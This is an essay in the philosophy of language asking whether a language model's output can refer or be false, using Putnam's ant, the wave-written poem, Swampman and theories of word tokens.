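# Accidental marks and considered utterances: when a string of symbols refers or says something false

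## The ants, the student and the language model

Reference is the relation between a representation, such as a name or a map, and the thing it stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) opens with the example "Barack Obama is a Democrat". The name picks out one man, and facts about him make the sentence true or false. Philosophers of language have long asked how a mark or a sound comes to refer to something. Computer scientists and linguists now ask this too, because language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce fluent sentences about people and places although much or all of their training material is text.

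*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) illustrates the problem with a story about a picnic, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants wander through the sand and happen to leave a trail that looks like the English sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician after whom the standard axioms for the arithmetic of whole numbers are named. The incompleteness result, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, is that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

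So Luke has said something false about Peano, and his message would mean the same thing even if nobody opened it. The ants haven't said anything. A picnicker can read their trail as a sentence, but Mandelkern and Linzen compare this to reading an omen into an eagle's flight, where the observer supplies the meaning.

A language model that outputs the same claim about Peano is a hard case because it shares something with both the ants and Luke. It resembles the ants in that it is at least doubtful whether it means to tell anybody anything. But the ants could have walked the same path if English had never existed, whereas the model could not have produced that string without a great deal of English writing, some of it about Peano. In this respect its output is closer to Luke's. This dependence on English doesn't show that the model says anything, though, because a photocopy of Luke's message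 depends on English too, and nobody thinks that a photocopier says things.

### Why the sentence has to be false

Luke's historical mistake makes the example more useful. Most people judge his message false, and only the reading on which "Peano" stands for Peano explains that judgement. If the name stood for whoever proved incompleteness, the message would be about Gödel and would be true. If it stood for nobody, it would be hard to say what was wrong with the message. We could not learn from a true sentence, such as "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete", whether the name refers to its bearer or to whoever fits the description, because there they are the same man.

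The idea that a false sentence is still about something appears as early as Plato's *Sophist*. In Fowler's 1921 translation, a visitor offers the young Theaetetus two sentences, "Theaetetus sits" and "Theaetetus, with whom I am now talking, flies". Theaetetus agrees that both are about him and that one is false. Plato needed the example because falsehood had come to look impossible. As the chapter *Plato's Sophist on False Statements* (2022) sets out the puzzle, a false statement says what is not, yet a statement cannot say nothing. If a false sentence is about something, it can misdescribe that thing and still say something.

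Philosophers still use judgments that a remark is false to work out what a word in it refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Kaplan's case of a speaker who sits with their back to a wall where a portrait of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap usually hangs. Someone has replaced it with a portrait of the politician Spiro Agnew. Without turning round, the speaker points behind them and says that "that" is a picture of one of the century's greatest philosophers. Kaplan counts the remark as false, so he takes "that" to refer to the portrait of Agnew. Alex Radulescu has defended the opposite view, that it refers to the absent portrait of Carnap. The test is therefore only as reliable as the judgment about whether the remark is false, and that judgment is much firmer in Luke's case than in Kaplan's.

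It also faces a difficulty with language models, since people often call their output false. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose among her essays. The output included praise for a line about Madonna and another about Instagram, and Guinzburg replied that she had written neither. Her complaint makes sense only if the output was about her essay, and Stone and Stojnić argue that every charge of "hallucination", the usual word for such fabrications, makes the same kind of assumption. A sceptic can reply that the picnicker too might look at the sand and mutter that it was Gödel, and would then be correcting a sentence of their own making. Critics who call a string false are committed to its having a meaning, but they could be mistaken about that.

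### Four questions in place of one

Luke's message differs from the ants' trail in more than one way, and each difference can occur without the others. The question of whether a language model's output "means anything" combines at least four separate questions.

Whether the ants' mark is a word depends on the distinction between types and tokens, which goes back to C. S. Peirce. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, illustrates it with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four word tokens, or particular inscriptions, but only two word types, the repeatable words "remember" and "homework". Luke's "Peano" is a token of a name. The ants have made something of the same shape, but it may not be a token of that name, or of any name. Shape does not settle which word a token belongs to. Stone and Stojnić point out that "racket" the sports equipment and "racket"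 the noise are two words with separate histories, although they look identical on the page. Mandelkern and Linzen avoid the issue by using "word" in a thin sense that covers any concrete string of symbols, even a meaningless one. In that sense the ants produce words too, and the remaining question is whether those words refer.

"Santa Claus" is a name by any ordinary standard, but it is doubtful whether it refers to anything. When a word does refer, we still have to ask whether the reference belongs to the word or to the person using it. Saul Kripke separated the two with an example that Bianchi (2019) quotes and examines in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." The name "Jones" refers to Jones, and this is its semantic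 reference. But the speakers are also, in some sense, talking about Smith. He is the speaker's referent, the object that a speaker wishes to talk about and believes to be what the word refers to. Bianchi doubts that there are really two kinds of reference here. He observes that if I mean to email one person and email another by mistake, nobody concludes that I emailed the first person in a special sense of "email". Even on his view, what a word refers to can differ from what its user had in mind, and that difference matters for language models. Kripke's definition of speaker's reference involves wishes and beliefs, which a model may lack. The words in the model's output could still refer to something, and Mandelkern and Linzen consider only the words.

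A sentence's truth conditions are the ways the world would have to be for it to be true. "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is true if Peano proved it and false if he did not. A string can contain words that refer and still have no truth conditions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a very crude model that picks single words at random from a body of human writing and copies them out one after another. Each copied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, they argue, because it comes from an inscription that did. The output as a whole is nearly always gibberish. Very occasionally it will read "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but Lederman and Mahowald hold that even then it has no truth conditions, because the words are in that order only by luck. Not everyone will share this judgement, but it is coherent, which is enough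 to show that reference and truth conditions are separate requirements.

To assert something is to put it forward as true and to answer for it. Lederman and Mahowald describe a page that falls out of a biography and flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, which starts making copies. The sentences on the copies are about Shakespeare and are true or false, just as they were in the book, but nobody asserted anything by making the copies. The biographer asserted those sentences when writing them, and the copies get their meaning from that. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning, which a mark has only because it comes from other marks that already had meaning. They contrast it with the basic or original meaning of what the biographer wrote, and they stipulate that only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce original meaning.

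For Luke's message, the answer to all four questions is "yes". For the ants' trail, the answer to the last three is "no", and so is the answer to the first unless one adopts the thin sense of "word". For a language model's output, the combinations in between are serious possibilities. Its words might refer although the model refers to nothing, or its sentences might be false although nobody has said anything false. Stone and Stojnić accept something close to the second combination. They argue that the string "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can express a true proposition when the chatbot Claude outputs it, and they leave aside whether Claude means anything by it.

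### How a language model produces text

A language model works on chunks of text, such as whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Engineers also call these chunks "tokens", but "model tokens" is a safer name because they have little to do with Peirce's distinction. In the first stage of training, an automatic procedure goes through an enormous amount of mostly human writing and adjusts the model's numerical settings so that the model gives a high probability to the chunk that comes next. To generate text, the software draws a chunk according to these probabilities, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again. After the first stage, developers usually train the model further on feedback. In one common method, people rate sample answers, a second system (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further adjustments make the language model more likely to produce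 answers that score well. Designers never decide what a particular sentence should convey. Stone and Stojnić contrast this with a program that writes a bank's form letters by putting customer data into words its designers chose for the purpose. The letter's meaning comes from those designers in a fairly transparent way, but a chatbot's output cannot get its meaning that way.

### The argument from form

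This account of the machinery suggests a quick argument for grouping the model with the ants. The model receives only form, that is, strings of symbols. The arrangement of symbols does not determine what they stand for, so nothing the model receives could connect its words to the world, and those words do not refer.

Versions of the worry are much older than language models. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) traces it to John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, a thought experiment about manipulating symbols without understanding them, and to Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller 2020) set off the present debate about natural language understanding (NLU). Bender and Koller use "form" to mean any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation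 M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays constant across uses. A speaker with the intent i picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits it, and the listener works back from e through s to i. Training text contains the expressions but not the intents or conventional meanings. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn either relation, and they illustrate the point with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable and imitates the messages it intercepts.

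Bender and Koller's conclusion, however, is about what a model can learn, while the quick argument is about whether the words it produces refer. Mandelkern and Linzen note this difference. A photocopier has learned no relation between expressions and intents, yet the names on its copies still refer. To get from Bender and Koller's conclusion to the claim that a model's words lack reference, one needs the extra premise that words refer only if whatever produces them has some grasp of what they mean. Bender and Koller's argument is also limited to systems that learn from text alone, and many current models take in images as well.

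In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Understanding demands more than reference does, so this figure bears only indirectly on Luke's "Peano". In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case more on intention than on form. They argue that a speaker who borrows a name from other people has to intend to use it as they do. Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that the meaning of a sentence depends on such intentions.

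Mandelkern and Linzen reject the argument from form but grant its premise that the arrangement of symbols does not determine what the symbols stand for. They object to how the argument describes the input, arguing that the text that goes into a model, unlike the ants' trail, consists of strings that people have already used to refer to things.

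## Why looking like a sentence is not enough

That reply gives a string's history more weight than its shape. The argument for doing so starts with an example in the first chapter of Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). An ant crawls over a patch of sand, and by chance its path ends up looking like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam asks whether the ant has drawn a picture of Churchill, and expects most people to say, after a little thought, that it hasn't. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it didn't set out to draw anybody. People can see the line as Churchill, as they see faces in clouds, but the line doesn't depict him.

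### From the caricature to the name

Putnam concludes that resemblance is not sufficient for depicting Churchill or referring to him. It isn't necessary either, since the printed words "Winston Churchill" stand for him and look nothing like him. This might seem to put words out of danger, because they never depended on looking like what they stand for. So Putnam changes the story and has the line take the shape of the letters WINSTON CHURCHILL, again by accident. This shape doesn't refer to Churchill, he holds, although the same shape does in almost any book that contains it. (Even in a book the letters alone don't settle the matter, because an American novelist of the early twentieth century had the same name.)

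Someone could use "picture" more loosely, so that a cloud or an ink blot is a picture of whatever it looks like, and we could study that relation without asking about anyone's intentions. But it wouldn't explain how a name refers, because the ants' "Peano" looks like other inscriptions of the name and not like Peano himself.

Putnam grants that the ant's line would have depicted Churchill if the ant had seen him, had been able to draw him and had done so on purpose. But he thinks that appealing to intention only moves the problem. To intend a line to stand for Churchill, one must already be able to think about Churchill, and we then have to explain what makes that thought about him. If a shape in the sand can't be about Churchill just because of its shape, it is hard to see how a shape in the mind could be. Putnam calls the belief that some signs have a built-in connection to what they stand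 for a "magical" theory of reference. He compares it to the old idea that knowing a person's true name gives one power over them.

To argue against the magical theory of mental images, Putnam imagines a planet where people have never seen or imagined a tree. A passing spaceship accidentally drops a picture of one. The inhabitants wonder whether it shows a building, a canopy or some kind of animal, but they never guess right. One of them later has a mental image exactly like the one someone on Earth has when picturing a tree. Putnam denies that this image represents a tree. A defender can reply that a causal route still leads from real trees to the picture and from the picture to the image. Putnam therefore removes that route in a second version, where the "picture" is the result of spilled paint and the spaceship comes from a planet that has no trees either. The inhabitant's mental image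 is unchanged, but nothing remains that could make it an image of a tree rather than of anything else.

Reciting words in one's head does not make them refer to anything either. Putnam imagines monkeys hitting typewriter keys at random for millions of years and producing what looks like a perfect description of trees. A person then memorises it and recites it silently without understanding it. In a variation, the words are Japanese, and a hypnotist has convinced a person who knows no Japanese that they understand the language. The person feels that they understand the words but can't say what the words mean if asked. Putnam infers that understanding is an ability to use words in the right situations, and that no image, feeling or silent recitation amounts to it.

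The monkeys' text has no connection to trees, so someone who recites it has no reference to pass on. But the Japanese words might come from a book about trees. If so, they may still refer even though the person reciting them doesn't understand them, just as the words on a photocopy can.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls the principle behind these cases a "causal constraint": a term can't refer to an object without the right kind of causal link to it. This is a necessary condition, and it doesn't specify which links are of the right kind. Putnam's own formulation is looser, since he allows us to refer to things we have had no contact with if we can describe them in terms of things we have had contact with. Without this allowance, nobody could refer to the first child born in the next century.

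The constraint is also more controversial than the verdict on the ant. *Brains in a Vat*, a critical study of Putnam's chapter, argues that his account, together with other assumptions he makes, implies that we cannot know what we mean or think. It also argues that fixing this problem would undermine his argument for the causal theory. One can accept that criticism and still hold that the ant drew nobody. The ant had no contact with Churchill and no intention to draw him, so the example doesn't show which of the two it would have needed to depict him.

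### Two machines in conversation

Putnam next considers a machine that talks well. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Putnam adapts this into a "Turing test for reference", in which the judge tries to find out through conversation whether the partner's words refer to the same things as the judge's own. He thinks that the test is excellent in practice, but that a machine could pass it without its words referring to anything.

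Putnam's machine can chat about apples and fields but has no sense organs or limbs. If engineers connected two of these machines, they would go on exchanging convincing replies forever, even if the rest of the world disappeared. Human talk is connected to the world through perception and action. Seeing an apple leads someone to say "I see an apple", and deciding to buy apples leads them to the shop. The machines have neither connection, so Putnam calls their exchange syntactic play, which resembles intelligent conversation only in the way the ant's line resembles a caricature.

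Putnam notices that the comparison between the ant and the machine isn't exact. The ant would have traced the same line if Churchill had never existed, but the programmers would presumably not have written the same program in a world without apples. Putnam thinks this connection is too weak for reference, partly because the same machine could have existed without apples, though this is extremely improbable. More importantly for him, the machine would carry on unchanged if apples stopped existing.

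Neither reason is convincing as it stands. The ants produced an exact duplicate of Luke's message without any help from Peano, but Luke's message still refers to him. Luke isn't sensitive to Peano's continued existence either. Peano died in 1932, and people kept using his name as before. The remaining reason is that the machines completely lack perception and action, and Luke does differ from them in this respect. He has never met Peano, but he sees and handles the books in which he reads about him.

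Like Putnam's machines, a language model trained only on text has none of the connections to things that Putnam required. But its output depends closely on what people have written about apples, which is a far richer connection than a programmer's general knowledge of fruit. Models that also take in images have at least one of the connections he required. Putnam also considered whether the machine refers, without asking separately whether its words do. Mandelkern and Linzen count chatbots' apparently ordinary linguistic interactions as evidence for treating them as members of our speech community, but only prima facie evidence. Putnam's machines are a reason for that caution, because they would interact in the same ways.

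### A poem from the sea and a man from a swamp

A year after Putnam's book, "Against Theory" (1982), by the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels, replaced the ant with the sea. Someone walking along a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's *A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal* in the sand. The walker recognises the writing as English verse and may feel no need to ask who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and recedes, leaving the second stanza below the first.

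*Against Theory, now with bots!* (Siraganian, 2021) recounts the argument that the walker can explain the marks in only two ways. Either some agent meant the words, perhaps a living sea or the ghost of Wordsworth, or a mechanical process such as erosion produced the marks. If the process was mechanical, Knapp and Michaels say, the marks merely seem to be words and are "accidental likenesses of language". They then imagine that a small submarine surfaces, people in white lab coats climb out, and one of them shouts that it worked. The walker will change their mind again because there is now evidence of an author, although the marks have not changed.

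The wave's marks are more like ordinary writing than the ants' are, since they form eight rhyming lines that match a text by Wordsworth word for word. But the match is a coincidence, because nothing connects the water to Wordsworth, so the wave case, like the ant case, removes both intention and history. Knapp and Michaels nevertheless draw a conclusion about intention alone, that the meaning of a text is identical to what its author intended. The example shows at most that marks with no intention behind them have no meaning. Even then, when there is an author, intention need not settle what each word refers to. Luke wants to say something true, and in that sense he wants to name whoever proved incompleteness, but his message is still about Peano.

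Donald Davidson's Swampman example comes closer to removing history alone. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica walks out of the swamp, appears to return his friends' greetings in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson denies that the replica means anything by its sounds, or that it has any thoughts at all. He argues that it can't recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and can't mean what he meant by "house", because it never learned the word in a setting that could have given the word that meaning.

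Of the things the ants lack, Swampman lacks only a past. It can see, act and answer follow-up questions, so Putnam's complaint about the coupled machines doesn't apply to it, and Davidson's verdict is much harder to accept than the verdict on the ants. If Swampman looks at a house, calls it "a house" and walks in through the door, it seems stubborn to say that the sound means nothing. Davidson's view is easier to defend for a name like "Peano". Swampman has had no contact with any person or book that could have passed the name on, and its abilities don't connect it to an Italian who died in 1932. Even on Davidson's view, the problem may be temporary, because Swampman begins to acquire a history as soon as Davidson's friends start talking to it.

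A language model is close to being Swampman's opposite. Its words have a long history in human writing, but it is unclear whether it has anything like a speaker's thoughts and intentions. If that history is enough for reference, the model's "Peano" has a stronger claim to refer than Swampman's. Swampman's has the stronger claim if what suffices is a speaker's inner organisation, unless the model turns out to have that too.

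### What readers bring to the sand

The most common objection is that people can read the trail, and if a picnicker understands it, it must have a meaning. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover apply this idea to free speech. In *Robotica* (2018) they argue that the US Constitution should protect the output of programs such as Siri even if no intention lies behind it, because "meaning resides in the receiver of information". In their version of the beach example, the tides happen to form a peace symbol at a time of political unrest. Siraganian objects that replacing the poem with a symbol makes the case look easier than it is, since a simple icon can plausibly turn up by accident and doesn't depend on the grammar of any language. The critic Toril Moi raises the same objection as Collins and Skover, but about the poem itself. She argues that the walker sees at once that there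 are words in the sand, and she can't see how to turn them back into mere marks without a "willed forgetting".

The protest confuses finding a meaning with giving one. A reader who finds a meaning can get it wrong. If Luke's teacher takes "Peano" for a misspelling of "piano", the teacher has misread the message. Suppose the ants trace the word GIFT in the sand. An English picnicker reads it as a present, and a German one reads it as poison, the German meaning of "Gift". If Luke had written the word, at least one of them might be mistaken about what he wrote. With the ants, there is nothing to be mistaken about, because each picnicker is giving the shape a meaning from a language they already know.

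Moi is still partly right. Siraganian's reply to her, that to read marks at all is already to treat them as intended, seems too strong. A picnicker who watched the ants make the trail can read it aloud and explain what it would mean if somebody had written it, without supposing that anybody did. So reading doesn't require belief in an author, though it does require a practice in which English speakers use those shapes, and the ants had no part in it.

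Stanley Fish, who used to argue that readers make meaning, imagines a rock that seems to have the word "help" carved into it. He says that once you decide erosion made the grooves, you lose all interest in interpreting them. The difference matters to a rescue party, because only a carved "help" is evidence that somebody is in trouble.

But suppose that a stranded hiker finds Fish's rock and waits beside it, hoping that a pilot will read it. Although nobody has altered the grooves, the rock now carries a message from the hiker, who knows English and wants the pilot to recognise a plea. It doesn't follow that the grooves were a plea the year before. Similarly, a picnicker who photographs the ants' trail and sends it to Luke's class as a serious answer has said something false about Peano, but the ants still haven't. Liking how the marks look isn't enough, so someone who can't read English and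 copies the trail onto a vase as decoration has said nothing about Peano.

People adopt machine text in this way whenever they paste a chatbot's answer into an email and sign it. The email then has an author who means it, but this doesn't settle whether the answer was about anything before that person adopted it.

Some literary theories appeal to readers more carefully. *Texts Without Authors* compares six theories of what fixes the meaning of a literary work, considers which could apply to AI-generated works, and finds only two promising. According to conventionalism, the conventions of the language fix the meaning. According to postulated author hypothetical intentionalism, the meaning is roughly what a suitable reader would take an imagined author to have intended. Both let a text have a meaning without a real author, but the comparison assumes that the AI works have a meaning. Without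 some further condition, both theories would also give the ants' trail a meaning, since it is easy to imagine an author for it. They may help us interpret something once we have decided that it is a text, but we would first have to decide whether the ants' trail is one.

### The wave poem and the chatbot

Knapp and Michaels had already considered whether computers can speak in "Against Theory". They answered that, since there is no language without intention, "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions", and they left that issue to empirical inquiry. Siraganian, writing in 2021 about assistants such as Siri and Alexa, thought the answer still seemed to be no.

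After chatbots became popular, *Critical Inquiry*, which had published the essay, returned to it in *Again Theory* (2023), an online forum on language, meaning and intent. Matthew Kirschenbaum wrote the introduction, and Hannes Bajohr contributed "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach". In *Presence in Language Learning Models*, a response to the forum, Katz (2023) reports that from Knapp and Michaels's point of view, ChatGPT's texts are not really texts, and people who take them to mean something are deluded, though perhaps harmlessly.

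Underwood (2023), in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that language models vindicate twentieth-century cultural theory's thesis that language is a system that shapes what people can think, as well as a tool individuals use to express their thoughts. The 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" had described modelling language without communicative intent as misdirected effort. Underwood replies that the effort's success favours theories that treat meaning as collective.

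How much this success favours them depends on what kind of success it is. If it is producing fluent and useful text, Putnam's coupled machines would be equally successful, and he thought they referred to nothing. Underwood also observes that ChatGPT works better than its predecessor because its developers trained it to tell its own words from those of the person it is talking to, and he concludes that even language models have to make inferences about speakers and intentions. This does make them different from the sea, but representing someone's intentions is different from having intentions of one's own, and Knapp and Michaels asked about having them.

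Underwood's emphasis on the collective exposes a gap in the wave argument. Knapp and Michaels offer a choice between an agent who means the words and a natural accident. A chatbot's sentence about Peano may have no agent behind it, but it isn't an accident either, because it derives from human writing. One can still deny that the sentence means anything, but the wave argument relies on coincidence, so the denial needs a different argument.

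Other replies dispute the claim that meaning and intention are identical. Katz points out that a student who writes an essay for a class mainly intends to complete the assignment and get a decent grade, but that isn't what the essay means. He also describes an experiment by the artist Rhea Myers, who combined words from a list of negative terms with words from Wikipedia's article on the digital humanities so that an algorithm would register the result as criticism. Myers clearly intended something, but the string is not a sentence, and nothing in it is true or false. The ants' trail, by contrast, has the form of a sentence but no intention behind it.

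A recent exchange about interpreting novels makes it less clear what intention is. In *What if?*, a reply to an essay Michaels published in December 2025, Bewes accepts that authors' intentions contribute to what a work means but denies that they determine it. Bewes also notes that one sympathetic critic, Nicholas Brown, allows intention to be a purposiveness in the work itself, without requiring an event in the artist's mind. If intention needs no such event, lacking a mind would not by itself put a chatbot in the same position as the sea. If intention has to be a mental state, Knapp and Michaels's position keeps its force, but it then needs the empirical inquiry into machines that they left to others.

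Some critics have turned from what machine text means to how it affects readers. Bajohr's *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* starts from the premise that people have always assumed an unknown text was written by a human, and argues that this assumption will give way to growing doubt as machine text spreads. In *Surface Reading LLMs*, Bajohr (2025) goes on to propose studying the textual surface itself, where machine writing enters human communication. Bunz's *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* (2026) emphasizes the underlying process, and argues that a model's calculation of meaning relates to the world differently from ours even where the results look alike. These projects are compatible, because text that looks like human writing can change how people read, whatever we conclude from Putnam's ant about whether the text refers.

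### Whether the trail is an instance of the sentence

Another argument that the trail says something false does not depend on readers. "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is an English sentence, and it has its English meaning whoever or whatever produces it. The trail is an instance of that sentence, so it has that meaning and is false.

The meaning of a sentence type often isn't enough to give an instance truth conditions. Wordsworth's second line is "I had no human fears". In English, "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing, or to a character for whom the author speaks, and there is no such person in the beach case. The sentence about Peano has no "I", but it is in the past tense, which places the proof before the time of speaking, and it contains a surname that more than one person has had. English has rules for getting from a use of these words to what they pick out, but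 an accidental trace isn't a use of them, so the rules don't apply.

The other weakness is the claim that the trail is an instance of the sentence. A ten-pound note is worth ten pounds whoever holds it. But if a leaking pipe happened to stain a sheet of paper with exactly the same design, the sheet would be worth nothing, because the Bank of England didn't issue it. Triangles are different, since any figure with three straight sides is a triangle, however it came about. The defence works only if sentences are like triangles, so that having the right shape is enough to make something an instance.

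An ant trail that spells GIFT suggests that shape alone doesn't make a mark an instance of a word. If it did, the trail would be both the English word for a present and the German word for poison. Defenders of the shape view can accept this and say that the trail is ambiguous. But when a person writes an ambiguous note, it usually has one meaning that the writer had in mind or that the circumstances favour, whereas the trail would have every meaning that its shape has in any language. Anyone who finds that too many has to explain what, besides shape, makes a mark an instance of one word rather than another.

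## When a mark is a token of a word

A word can take very different forms and still be the same word. The *Oxford English Dictionary* lists two current spellings of "color" and eighteen historical ones, and Hawthorne and Lepore (2011), in *On Words*, add that people can speak a word, sign it, print it in Braille or send it by semaphore. Mistakes produce more variants. If Luke had typed "Paeno", he would have misspelled Peano's name, but he would still have written it.

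Different words can also share a shape, as "racket" for tennis and "racket" for noise do. Those two differ in meaning, but two words can be different even when they share both a shape and a meaning. Stojnić (2021), in *Just Words*, mentions that the word for a dog in Mbabaram, an Aboriginal language of Australia, is "dog". Neither English nor Mbabaram borrowed the word from the other, so these are two words that match in sound and meaning, and the only obvious difference between them is where they came from.

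To explain what besides its shape makes a mark a token of a word, philosophers have appealed to the speaker's intention, the mechanism that produces speech, and sensitivity to grammar. The ants' trail is not a word on any of these views, but the views differ on whether the chatbot's output consists of words.

### Intending to repeat a word

Kaplan (1990), in *Words*, describes an imaginary experiment in which an experimenter says a name, such as "Rudolf" or "Alonzo", and the subject repeats it after a count of five. If the subject has a squeaky voice or poor hearing, the result may sound little like the original, but we would still say that the subject is repeating the name as well as they can. A second subject ignores the experimenter and recites names from a prepared list. Even if this subject's sounds happen to match the experimenter's just as well as the first subject's, Kaplan says,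 this isn't repetition. Whether a subject repeats a word depends on the intention to repeat it, and resemblance is only evidence of that intention.

This view rests on the idea that a word is something with a history. Somebody coins it, other people hear or read it and store it in memory, and they later pass it on. Tokens belong to the same word because they descend from the same coinage, and they needn't look alike. Kaplan accepts that his own first name and David Hume's are therefore different words. His parents named him in honour of Hume, but in doing so they created a new name with the same spelling.

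Luke passes this test easily. He picked up Peano's name from a book or a teacher, kept it in memory and meant to use it. The ants did none of this. In *Words on Words*, his 2011 reply to critics, Kaplan imagines that every copy and memory of *Hamlet* has disappeared, and that a million monkeys at typewriters then produce a play with exactly the same letters. He would count it as a new work with a new name for a new prince. Kaplan grants the monkeys more than Putnam did, but the ants still wouldn't say anything about Peano on his view, because any name they had created would be a new one and not Peano's.

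Kaplan says little about machines. In 1990 he left open how words travel through electronic media, like the one that carries Luke's message. By 2011 he was leaning towards the view that a digital recording can contain words even though nobody can read a disc by eye. But a recording stores words that a person has already produced, whereas a chatbot generates new text. If using a word requires an intention to use it, and the chatbot has no intentions, its output contains no words.

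Hawthorne and Lepore object that speakers rarely have in mind an earlier utterance that they mean to repeat. People can even learn a word without encountering an example of it, for instance when someone tells them that the letters b, a, b, y spell an English word for an infant. Kaplan replies that he never meant to deny this, and that speakers draw the word from memory and don't need to remember where they got it.

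A more serious disagreement concerns failed attempts. Hawthorne and Lepore propose a principle they call Tolerance, which says that a performance is of a certain word only if it meets the local community's standards for that word. Kaplan concedes that an accident victim who tries to give a name and telephone number, but produces only a grunt that sounds a bit like "row", has said nothing. But he refuses to generalise from this case. He cites a note from the philosopher Philippa Foot, whose handwriting was so bad that he could make out few of the words, though she had obviously filled the page with English words. Stojnić also rejects Tolerance, arguing that it confuses which word somebody produced with how an audience can tell.

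Tolerance wouldn't make the ants' trail a word in any case, because it states only a necessary condition. Their perfectly legible trail could meet that condition and still not be a word. Hawthorne and Lepore themselves are pessimistic about finding an interesting general answer to when two utterances are of the same word.

### Slips of the tongue

Stojnić's case against intention comes from the psychology of speech. In the leading models, a speaker first forms a message that isn't yet in words, such as a thought about cats. The concept of a cat then activates an entry in the speaker's mental lexicon, the part of long-term memory that stores what each word means and how it behaves grammatically. Activation spreads to related entries, such as "rat" and "dog", and the most active entry is chosen, a step psychologists call lexical selection. Later stages determine the chosen entry's grammatical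 form, its sounds and the mouth movements needed to say it.

Speech errors arise at different stages. A speaker who says "fig beet" for "big feet" has selected the right words and then misplaced their sounds, while one who says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket" has selected the wrong word.

Stone and Stojnić give the example of someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". In a trivia contest this speaker would lose the point, even if everyone could tell it was a slip. The sentence is false because it contains the word "rats" with its usual meaning, yet the speaker intended to say "cats", not "rats". So intending to say a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing it.

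Kaplan knew of such cases and had experienced a few himself. He describes a speaker who stops to ask, "Did I just say 'Eleanor'? I meant 'Harriett'." He calls these cases exotic, but even one is a problem for his view, because if the speaker's intention determined which word was uttered, the wrong name could never come out. A defender might suppose that the speaker also had a hidden intention to say "Eleanor". Stojnić finds this implausible, because in the psychological models a competing entry is selected for being more active, whatever the speaker intends.

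The contestant who said "rats" still intended to speak English and answer a question. Someone could therefore hold that a speaker must intend to produce words of some language, while the mechanism determines which words come out. Slips of the tongue don't refute this weaker requirement, and a chatbot would fail to meet it if it had no intentions.

Stojnić's own theory replaces intention with selection and history. Two utterances are of the same word if the lexical entries that the speakers selected go back to the same coining through a chain of people who learned the word from one another. This has some odd consequences. Suppose two people both say "My grandmother lied" when they mean that she died. If one selected the wrong word and the other selected "died" but fumbled the first sound, they made the same noise but used different words. Stojnić accepts this, and even allows that a grunt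 can be a very badly pronounced "dog". To make this easier to accept, Stojnić distinguishes the word somebody produced from what we would report them as having said, which varies with our purposes.

The theory gives a clear result for the picnic, whatever one thinks of the grunt. Luke selected a lexical entry that goes back to the naming of Peano, while the ants have no lexicon and so selected nothing. Stojnić also discusses an accidental inscription that reads "Nice day today". Someone can hand it to another person to convey that the day is nice, but it still contains no English words. By the same reasoning, a picnicker who sends Luke's class a photograph of the ants' trail conveys a falsehood about Peano using marks that are not words.

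### Whether a model selects words

Stone and Stojnić extend this theory to language models. A model receives "racket" as one or more model tokens, with nothing to indicate which word it is. For each occurrence, the model computes a contextual embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. A mechanism called attention feeds information from related parts of the text into this calculation.

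Early in training, the lists for different occurrences of "racket" differ only by small random amounts. But a "racket" near "serve" and "fault" calls for different predictions from a "racket" near "din" and "awful". As training improves the predictions, it makes the lists for the two kinds of occurrence more different, until each kind has a stable pattern. When the trained model generates text, one of these patterns becomes active and affects the output, much as a selected entry does in a speaker. The patterns also have the right sort of history, since they formed through exposure to words that people wrote. Stone and Stojnić conclude that chatbots generally output words, whereas a wave that leaves the shape of "Spain" in the sand does not.

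There is good evidence that models separate word senses in roughly this way, but the comparison with human speech is weaker in other respects. Human speakers start with a message, and they make a slip when they select a word that doesn't fit it. Stone and Stojnić themselves say that chatbots generally have no prior information to put into words. If a chatbot outputs "Rats belong to the family Felidae", we can say that the sentence is false, but it is much less clear that the chatbot was supposed to select another word.

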